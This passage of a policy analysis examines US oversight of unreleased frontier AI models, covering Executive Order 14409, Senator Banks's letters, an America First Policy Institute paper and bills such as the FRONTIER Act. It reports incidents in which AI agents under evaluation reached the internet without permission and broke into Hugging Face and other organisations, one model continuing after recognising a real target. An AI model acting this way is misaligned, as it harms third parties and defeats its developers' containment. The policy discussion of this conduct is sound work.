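Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's public announcement mentions notifying a government agency, so the table uses public disclosure as the latest point when the authorities could have learned of their cases. Officials may have heard earlier in private. The last column covers whether a review like the one in Executive Order 14409 would have applied if it had been in place.

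| Model and incident | Release status | Who noticed first | Longest delay before authorities knew | Would a release review have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI prototype, Hugging Face | Unreleased, no release planned | Hugging Face | 5 days to learn of the break-in, 10 to learn of OpenAI's role | Only if OpenAI volunteered it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hugging Face | In staged release | Hugging Face | Same | Yes |
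| Opus 4.7 | Released; status during the test unclear | Anthropic, in a later search | Up to 4 months | Yes, before release |
| Mythos 5 | Trusted partners only | Anthropic, in a later search | Up to 4 months | Yes, before partners had access |
| Anthropic research model | Unreleased | Anthropic, in a later search | Up to 4 months | Only if Anthropic volunteered it |
| Medicare portal | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 2 to 4 months | Depends on the model's status |

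The delay in disclosing the Hugging Face break-in looks short because the count starts with the break-in. OpenAI's staff had first noticed agents on the internet about eight weeks before the company's disclosure. The delay was also shorter because Hugging Face noticed the break-in. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July knew about the intrusions. Anthropic acted quickly once it began looking. It started its search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and contacted the three organisations on 27 July.

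A release review might not have prevented the incident, even where it would have applied. A high score for Mythos 5 on the order's cyber test would have shown officials that the model needed careful containment, but not that Irregular's test environment had an open connection. The order also does not require companies to report an incident.

The missing safeguards also explain more about these incidents than whether the models had been released. Every model in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, released or not, was running without the full protections that customers get. OpenAI found in later experiments that a model could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both claims come from the companies themselves,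 but they are consistent with each other and strengthen the case for rules that also cover released models.

These cases can't show how common such incidents are. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days show the risk is real but do not establish an industry pattern. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records, and it urged other developers to do the same. A company that has not searched its records may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

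## What have Senator Banks and the America First Policy Institute proposed?

Two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, began asking the Trump administration what it should know about unreleased models. The America First Policy Institute then named the problem and suggested three ways to fix it. In August, Banks quoted the institute in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The idea of extending Executive Order 14409 to undisclosed models came from the institute. Banks asked questions and recommended topics for officials to consider, and his letter contains no statutory text.

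### Banks's letters before the break-in

Banks raised AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems, several times in 2026. In March, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), he asked Secretary of War Pete Hegseth whether AI could become so good at this work that each advance would speed up the next, and whether that could give one country a lasting lead. In April, he and Senator Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese spying, as his office announced in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

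Banks sent the May letter to Bessent and four other senior officials about five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. His office published the text as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He asked when companies should have to give the government their models, test results or other national security information, and what officials might need to know before a company deploys a model externally. He also asked which incidents companies should report at once. His examples were China stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model), a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company, and unexpected behaviour that threatens national security.

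Banks also pressed officials on how far they could rely on voluntary agreements. He asked them to consider what policies would fill the gap if a company refused, for financial or political reasons, to share a model or relevant information. The order that Trump signed about three weeks later was voluntary and did not fill that gap.

Banks nevertheless supported the order. He said in his June letter that it offered a blueprint for dealing with national security risks beyond cyber, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). He asked agencies to consider, in any voluntary testing, the possibility that AI will improve itself without human intervention. The order's classified test measures only cyber capabilities, so officials would need a different test to act on this request.

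In May Banks wrote that AI that outperforms people at AI research might be the most meaningful threshold anyone had yet described, and that America must reach it before China. He therefore wants American companies to build the systems that he also wants officials to watch. He called this a "dual mandate" but did not explain which goal should take priority if government testing slowed a company's research.

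### The institute's four problems

The America First Policy Institute published *Under the Radar* in the summer, after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models and before Banks quoted the paper on 5 August. The paper argued that a model's implications for national security begin when a company trains it, so officials shouldn't have to wait for its release. It described four problems.

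The first is that thousands of employees may use a model with new abilities before the government learns of it. The institute thinks that hacking ability at the level of Mythos 5 is already a "must-have" for national security agencies, and that companies should not be able to keep anything better to themselves.

The second problem is theft. An adversary that stole an undisclosed model might gain cyber and biological weapons capabilities better than anything American defenders have. An adversary could steal any model, but the institute argues that the consequences would be worse if officials had never seen the model and had no comparable tool of their own. It gives no example of such a theft.

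Third, the institute argues that employees typically have unrestricted access to the most powerful undisclosed models, and that an untrustworthy employee could use one to automate attacks on American infrastructure.

The last problem is that controls written for older models don't cover new ones. The Commerce Department imposed its June controls after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models. According to a reportedly leaked copy, the department's letter named Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and did not mention successors or equivalents. A foreign employee who could no longer use Mythos 5 might therefore have been free to use a better model that Anthropic hadn't announced. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls.

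This is the best supported of the four problems because the evidence is the wording of a government letter, though that wording comes from a leak. It may also be the easiest to fix. The department could write its next letter to cover any model at least as capable as the one it names, and the company would then have to apply the controls to its undisclosed models too.

The institute was thinking of foreign governments and disloyal employees, and none of the four problems concerns a model that acts against its developer's instructions. The July break-ins did not involve a foreign government or a disloyal employee.

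### The figures on foreign staff

To support its concern about staff, the institute says that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all their researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. It cites its own research for these figures, and *Under the Radar* does not explain the method or give numbers for individual companies.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If half of all researchers were Chinese and only slightly more than half were foreign, almost none would come from other foreign countries, such as India, Canada or Britain. The 50% figure is best read as an upper limit, and the institute doesn't give a lower limit or a best estimate. It also doesn't specify what vetting these researchers lack, or whether it counts Chinese citizens who live permanently in the United States.

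The institute refers to well-documented links between Chinese individuals in American high-tech industries and espionage. Past espionage makes theft from AI companies a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show what share of employees pose a risk, or that anyone has used an undisclosed model for sabotage. Insiders would be a concern even without the figures, because one employee of any nationality could do serious damage with unrestricted access. Limiting what each employee can do with a model would address that risk more directly than counting employees by nationality.

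### One trigger and three options

The institute wants to require companies to disclose any model, at any stage of development, that performs "at or above the company's state-of-the-art level" on the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The threshold is the performance of the company's own best model, regardless of what competitors have, and a model that only matches it must also be disclosed. The institute chose this wording so that a company couldn't avoid disclosure by altering a model slightly or by insisting that it didn't intend to release that version.

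The institute is less clear about whether a model must also reach a minimum level of capability. Its general statement of the trigger sets no minimum, so read literally, it would require a company with weak models to disclose the best of them. But the paper is about "top" companies, and its mandatory option applies only to models that meet the order's threshold or probably would if tested.

The simplest option would leave the order as it is. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the other offices that run the voluntary framework would announce that the framework covers undisclosed models. They would interpret the order's phrase "under development" to mean that the government gets access as soon as a model reaches the institute's trigger. They could do this quickly, but the interpretation is a stretch because the order ties access to a planned release. The institute concedes that the order leaves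 unclear whether an assessment during development involves any access. Officials may already have settled this question in the unpublished framework. Companies could still refuse to give access.

Under the second option, the president would require top companies to submit such models immediately to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies. The institute argues that knowing about a model may not be enough, because defenders need to use it to find and repair weaknesses before others have similar tools. It does not say what legal power would let the president require this.

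The third option is regular reporting, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. Companies would report how capable their best undisclosed models are (including benchmark scores), how much computing power they devote to running them, and any weaknesses in the models or the infrastructure around them. The president could make the reports compulsory or voluntary. Officials would learn more about how heavily a company relies on a model from these reports than from a single test. But a model that reached the trigger just after one monthly report would go unreported for almost a month, about half of the two-month lead the institute attributes to undisclosed models.

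All three options would directly give the government only information about undisclosed models. None would make a model harder to steal, restrict which employees can use it or extend export controls to it, although officials could take those steps once they knew about the model. The options would initially cover only cyber capabilities, and the institute would add similar tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models became capable enough. It says companies value undisclosed models partly for their ability to do AI research but proposes no test for that ability, so the trigger would not cover it, even though it concerned Banks in March, May and June.

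The institute concludes that the government needs visibility "and probably access", but it does not choose between the options. It calls them narrow measures and plans to recommend something more comprehensive later.

### The letter to Bessent

Banks sent his letter on 5 August, six days after Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins and two days after an official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. Bessent was an obvious person to ask because he had helped shape the executive order and in June had called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy". *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that he became more active in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money.

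In the letter, which his office released under the title *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), Senator Jim Banks argued that testing before release works for most products but not for AI. The reasoning is that an ordinary product usually can't harm the public until it goes on sale, whereas an AI agent can break into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it. On this view, oversight has to cover models inside the company as well as those on the market.

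The July incidents support this argument, but Banks was wrong to suggest that other industries do not have the same problem. Governments already inspect laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and factories that handle toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners have a product to sell. This helps his case, because it shows that regulators can supervise dangerous work inside an organisation without waiting for a release.

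His account of the incidents was also somewhat selective. He stressed that both involved unreleased models and mentioned that one of Anthropic's three was an internal research model. But he didn't mention Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real target. Opus 4.7 was a released model, so oversight that applied only to unreleased models would not have covered it.

Banks recommended that Bessent consider five topics:

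- How would a "FINRA for AI", or some other oversight structure, deal with undisclosed or internally deployed models? Which information about them matters most for national security and public safety?
- What threats do undisclosed models pose, and how do developers plan to keep more capable systems contained? What should the country prepare for if the next generation tries to escape?
- How well do companies protect undisclosed models from theft, and how hard would it be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones?
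- When do companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially? How can government and industry prepare for the risks from AI agents that do this research inside a company?
- How does the Chinese government think about the risks from highly capable agents, and has it considered oversight of China's own non-public models?

He asked for a staff-level briefing on these topics within 60 days.

Banks adopted the institute's term and its concern about theft, but he did not repeat its claims about foreign employees. He added questions about containment and automated research, which are closer to what had just happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not endorse any of the institute's three options. The press release is a little stronger than the letter because it says Banks recommended that the administration close potential gaps. In the letter, he wrote that effective oversight "must account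 for powerful internal or undisclosed models" and left the method to Bessent.

### A "FINRA for AI"

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Its members fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it and must approve its rules.

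Others had already suggested FINRA as a model for AI, but the idea became prominent on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Independent technical experts would sit on its board, and it would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported.

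Within a week, reports emerged that the administration was considering something similar. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. It was still unclear how the regulator would assess models, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. The plan could still change when Banks asked Bessent, one of its designers, how a "FINRA for AI" would handle undisclosed models.

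The question exposed a weakness in the public proposals. Hassabis and the drafters of the executive order both tied review to a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted outside scrutiny of models before they reach the public. The body Hassabis proposed might be able to slow development, but it would first have to know what a company was developing.

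An AI regulator might avoid this problem by supervising its members' conduct every day, as the real FINRA does, and not only when they launch something. With comparable powers, it could ask a company which models its staff were using. It would also need the power to make companies join, since one such as Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing, would have little commercial reason to join and pay fees.

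Congress would probably have to grant such powers. Even a body created by the industry would need a law, partly to protect its members from accusations of running a cartel, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). By September, Trump and several Republicans had repeated that they did not want to constrain the industry. Within the industry, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of AI companies setting the rules for everyone.

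### Banks's rule for talks with China

Banks opposes arms-control agreements with China on AI. In May he argued that the Chinese government has a long history of breaking its commitments and that compliance would be harder to monitor than for nuclear weapons. He proposed a narrower test, which asks whether a policy would serve American interests even if the United States adopted it alone. If so, he said, officials should discuss with China whether it would adopt the policy too. In August he applied the test to undisclosed models and autonomous agents, and recommended that Bessent consider raising their risks in upcoming talks.

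Suppose the United States required its companies to report undisclosed models because officials needed the information to defend American networks. If China adopted a similar rule and followed it, both governments would know more about the most dangerous systems in their own countries. If China cheated, the United States would still have its own companies' reports. A joint pause in training would fail Banks's test, because the United States would fall behind if it stopped and China kept training.

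The test protects the United States from relying on a promise that China might break. However, it gives American negotiators little to bargain with, since China knows that the United States would adopt the policy anyway. China would have to see some benefit in overseeing its own companies, which may be why Banks wanted to know how the Chinese government understands the risks. His claim that the United States would be "no worse off" also does not account for the risk that officials might reveal something during the talks about what American companies have built.

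The test also can't show whether mandatory disclosure is good policy. Someone who believes disclosure would slow American companies without making the country safer would conclude that it fails the test and see no reason to offer it to China.

### What happened after the letter

Bessent does not appear to have replied publicly, and neither the Treasury nor Banks's office appears to have announced a briefing. Staff may have held one in private, especially if it concerned the classified tests. The 60 days ended on 4 October, the same day Trump announced the task force under Jay Clayton. Bessent is a member of that task force.

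Bessent came closest to addressing the subject in mid-September, when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee. He urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability and argued that responsibility for what they build is the best guarantee of safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He also said the Treasury's mandate is "with the financial sector", which suggests he may not see general oversight of AI companies as his department's job.

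Liability could give a company a reason to contain its unreleased models, since the victim of a break-in may be able to sue even if the model was not on sale. But victims can sue only after the damage is done, and only if they have noticed the break-in, which two of the victims in Anthropic's case had not. The prospect of a lawsuit also would not help officials learn that a dangerous model exists, which was the point of Banks's first question.

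In his next AI letter, released on 14 August, Banks urged the administration to develop incentives for American companies to build open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, according to Reuters' *Republican Senator Urges Trump to Back Open-Weight AI Models Amid Industry Debate* (2026). He does not appear to have introduced a bill on undisclosed models. Other members of Congress proposed the bills that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described in mid-September, including one to create a federal office for AI security and another to require a means of shutting systems down.

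## Which bills in Congress would reach a model that is never released?

At least two bills would reach a model that is never released. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, a company would have to give the government information about a very large model from the time it began training it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require companies to report on the dangers of using their models internally, and it would let the Commerce Secretary stop that use in an emergency. Both bills define "deploy" as giving a model to someone outside the company, which excludes internal use, but some of their duties apply whether or not a company deploys a model.

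A third bill, by Senator Mark Warner, would apply only to models that a company is about to put on the market. It is harder to tell whether the other measures would reach an unreleased model, because their sponsors have announced them in outline or are still negotiating the wording. Press summaries rarely show whether a term such as "release" or "use" includes use by a company's own staff.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: duties that start with training

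On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation. The text mentions risks to national security, public safety, civil liberties and jobs.

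The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers developers as soon as they take steps to start such a training run. They must then take part in the programme and give the Energy Secretary whatever he requests to carry it out, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. A developer that refuses faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

A separate clause bars a developer from deploying a system unless the developer has met these duties. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise provide access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban doesn't cover internal use. A company that refused to cooperate could keep using its model for research if it was willing to pay at least $365 million a year.

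The department also could not reject a model. A company would have to take part in the tests to deploy its model, but it could do so whatever the results. The department could recommend ways to contain a dangerous system and draft options for Congress, including nationalisation, but they would take effect only if Congress acted.

Two phrases in the bill might exempt an internal model. The first limits covered developers to those that build a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A company could argue that a model it keeps for research is not for use in commerce. This argument looks weak, because the bill expressly includes a company that has only begun to train a model and has nothing to sell yet.

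The words "on request" are a bigger problem, because the bill doesn't require a company to announce that a model exists, and it doesn't explain what taking part in the programme involves. Officials could test a company's public models for years without learning about a stronger one in the same data centre. The Energy Secretary could probably solve this by making a standing request for notice of every training run above the threshold.

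The bill would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including what the tests had found about "automated AI development capabilities". The executive order and the America First Policy Institute's options leave that subject out. Senator Banks has been asking about it since March. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

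*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from MIRI, a research institute that works on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, called the bill "an exciting step" and found only small faults. The bill would not override any state law, so it offers less to those in Washington who mainly want to replace state AI laws with a federal standard. Biometric Update reported that this was the goal of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and of the White House. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which has had the bill since its introduction.

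Interest revived after the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this one. A much larger draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.), published by the U.S. Senate, repeats two of the bill's section headings, "Obligation to participate" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program". This suggests that another Republican supports the idea, though the terms under those headings may differ.

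### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed a broader measure, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill, and is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Roll Call (2026) reported that the 269-page text covered model safety and the effects of AI on workers, and had four more sponsors from the two parties. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism.

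Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill better reflects what they now want. They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The timing was at least partly a coincidence, since the June draft came before the break-in.

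The FRONTIER Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A company's duties grow with its size.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties that cover internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
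| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish a risk framework that covers internal use; undergo a yearly audit; report on internal-use risks every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period | Give an independent verifier access to staff, records and systems |

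Deploying a model under this bill means making it available to a third party for use, copying or modification. Lending it to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a company could send a model to a testing firm without triggering the duties that come with deployment. Executive Order 14409 leaves open whether such lending counts as deployment.

The duties on internal use are separate from this definition. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides "whether to internally utilize" each model. It must also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the government.

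The largest companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, both for using models internally and for releasing them. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time.

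Under these provisions, the verifier would see the systems themselves, but officials would get only summaries and reports. The bill doesn't explicitly require a list of the models a company's staff are using. Large developers would have to register, but the registration covers owners, addresses and contact persons. A quarterly summary might describe "internal use" in general without mentioning a particular undisclosed model, unless the Under Secretary's rules on the form of these reports prevented that.

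### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied in July

If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force and OpenAI had trained its unreleased prototype with more than 10^26 operations, the company would have needed a published policy on internal use. Its verifier could have asked to see the hacking tests, but OpenAI would not have had to tell the government before starting them.

The duty to report incidents might have made more difference. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, and a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has happened. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. If agents reaching the internet without permission qualifies, OpenAI's report would have been due around the beginning of June, about six weeks before the break-in. If only the break-in qualifies, the 72 hours would have started on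 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, and the report would have been due two days after the company made the matter public.

A definition that clearly included unauthorised internet access would therefore help officials more than a shorter deadline would. It would also produce more reports of harmless events, which a small new office would have to sort through.

### A company with no revenue

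To count as a large developer, a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, might easily spend a billion dollars in three years and still have almost no revenue. It would then not have to provide quarterly reports on internal use, a risk framework or an audit. The bill doesn't define revenue, so the outcome could depend on whether interest on the company's cash counts.

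If the company had trained a model above the threshold, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. But the Secretary would have few ways to learn that an order was needed. The sponsors could fix this by making it enough to meet either of the two tests. Nothing else in the bill depends on a developer having customers.

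### Stopping internal use by emergency order

The FRONTIER Act is the only published bill in this group that expressly lets the government halt a company's own use of a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict "development, deployment, or internal use" after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. For a risk to qualify, a single incident would have to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

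The Secretary would proceed in steps:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to wait.
- The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
- A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only on a fresh finding.
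- The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court rules otherwise.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Secretary could also issue a narrow order, such as one that lets staff use a model for ordinary programming but not for training its successor.

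The America First Policy Institute found a gap for successor models in the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which the FRONTIER Act would also close. An order under the Act would automatically extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would cover an equally dangerous model that the company had trained separately only if the Secretary named that model.

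A model that mainly speeds up AI research would be hard to stop under this section, because the bill's list of dangers does not include faster research. The Secretary would have to link it to a danger on the list. Harm on the scale of the July break-ins would not be enough to stop a model, although the Secretary could argue that the break-ins revealed a risk of something far worse.

The bill sets no separate start date for the emergency powers, so they would be available as soon as it became law. The reporting system would take longer, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers and the largest companies would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. For about 18 months, the Commerce Secretary might have the power to stop internal use but little independent information about it.

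### The case for and against the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte argued that regulation must keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, which also said that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would therefore stop states from requiring AI developers to make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target. The block covers fewer subjects than the three-year pause in the June draft, but it has no expiry date, so states that objected to the pause may object to this version too.

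Some Republicans object to federal involvement itself. In September, The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* reported that Representative Roger Williams of Texas wanted to avoid "too much government drama" and let companies compete first. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said that voters want guardrails but that working through them would take a lot of time. Neither was speaking specifically about the FRONTIER Act.

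One weakness of the bill is that the company chooses and hires its verifier, which gives the verifier a commercial reason to be lenient, although the Under Secretary can revoke the verifier's licence. Another is that the verifier must find that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count. If only the company's staff use the model, the company may get most of the benefits while everyone else bears most of the risk.

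The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under its emergency section. The administration could still act on other grounds, such as keeping a technology away from a foreign rival, so the limit might not have stopped the June export controls. But it would give companies a basis for a court challenge if officials used another law as a pretext.

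### Warner's two bills

In July, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require companies to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before they introduce it "into interstate or foreign commerce". Access includes the weights and the software needed to run the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also let officials demand the weights, but Warner's bill would require companies to give access without being asked. The 21-day period would be compulsory, unlike the 30 days in the executive order.

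The bill would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It sets no compute threshold, so a small but dangerous model could be covered. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of officials and outside experts would develop the tests for these capabilities.

But the bill almost certainly would not reach a model that the company keeps for itself. The heading refers to testing "prior to public release", the accompanying registry lists models "available to the public", and a company can remedy a breach by withdrawing the model from the market and giving the agency access. The bill contains no power to stop internal use. It doesn't define introduction into commerce, however, so a lawyer could argue that commercial research is commerce.

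Even for a model that a developer plans to release, the review could come after its staff have started using the model. If sharing Claude Mythos Preview with partners had counted as introducing it into commerce, the NSA would have received it by 17 March, three weeks after Anthropic's wider staff began using it.

In the bill's only other reference to unreleased models, the board would recommend ways for companies to assess the risk from employees with access to systems "developed or in development". This responds to the America First Policy Institute's worry about insiders, but the recommendations would not be binding. The bill's database of AI incidents would also be voluntary.

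On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He sought unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The bill would reportedly set up an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. Whether it would reach a model that is never released depends on when those days begin, which can't be settled without the bill's exact wording. The bill would cover such a model if the days run from the end of training, but would miss it, as the executive order does, if they are counted back from a release.

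Warner's argument for acting early applies to internal models however his bill is worded. He told Reuters that talk of human extinction was "over the top", but he feared that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He wanted Congress to pass safety protocols by the end of the year. Cruz was backing a rival bill at the time, which Warner had publicly declined to endorse as a first step.

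### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiations

The rival bill's supporters include Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Senate majority leader John Thune, who largely controls what the Senate votes on. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. In mid-September, WLRN still listed the three senators' bill as not yet formally introduced.

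Senate negotiators wanted the bill to include a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But Warner, who was reviewing the bill, told Reuters that a lot of it concerned reports after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said.

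A bill could contain all of these things. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and it might or might not cover what a company does with a model it has not released. A power to "block" a model is also ambiguous, since it could mean blocking its launch or shutting it off. The negotiators had not published a text that clarifies either point.

The main bargain appears to be that Republicans who are wary of federal rules would get the override of state laws they have wanted for years, and Democrats would get a federal law. Whether this trade would help oversight of internal models depends on the details, because some of the state laws that could be overridden already cover internal use.

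### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The public knows the bill from press accounts, chiefly CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and from a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which called it an early, private draft.

Companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review each company regularly and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

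The draft closely follows the FRONTIER Act in defining what is dangerous enough to justify a halt. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts noted that no incident disclosed so far had caused harm on that scale. But the test is based on risk, so the government could act before such harm occurred.

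The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ more on who can order a halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary issues the order and a court may review it later. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending "development, deployment, or internal use". A company could therefore continue to use a dangerous model until the judge ruled.

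That wording shows that Anthropic had internal use in mind. It also suggests that the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop internal use, since barring the other agencies from doing so would have little point if no agency could. But the press accounts refer only to blocking a model's "release or use", and a definition elsewhere in the draft could narrow that.

A Commerce Secretary under political pressure might act on thin evidence, and a judge offers some protection against this. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and the June export controls kept its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. But going to a judge would delay action. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for at most three days, and a court application could take that long to prepare.

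The draft is based on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June, which would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the draft keeps this wording, it could cover a company with no sales because of its research spending, which would make it stricter than the FRONTIER Act on that point.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier criticised a ten-year block on state regulation as "too blunt", and the company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law.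 Anthropic's position is consistent if its bill counts as strong, though Bullock's comparison gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### Bills known mostly from announcements

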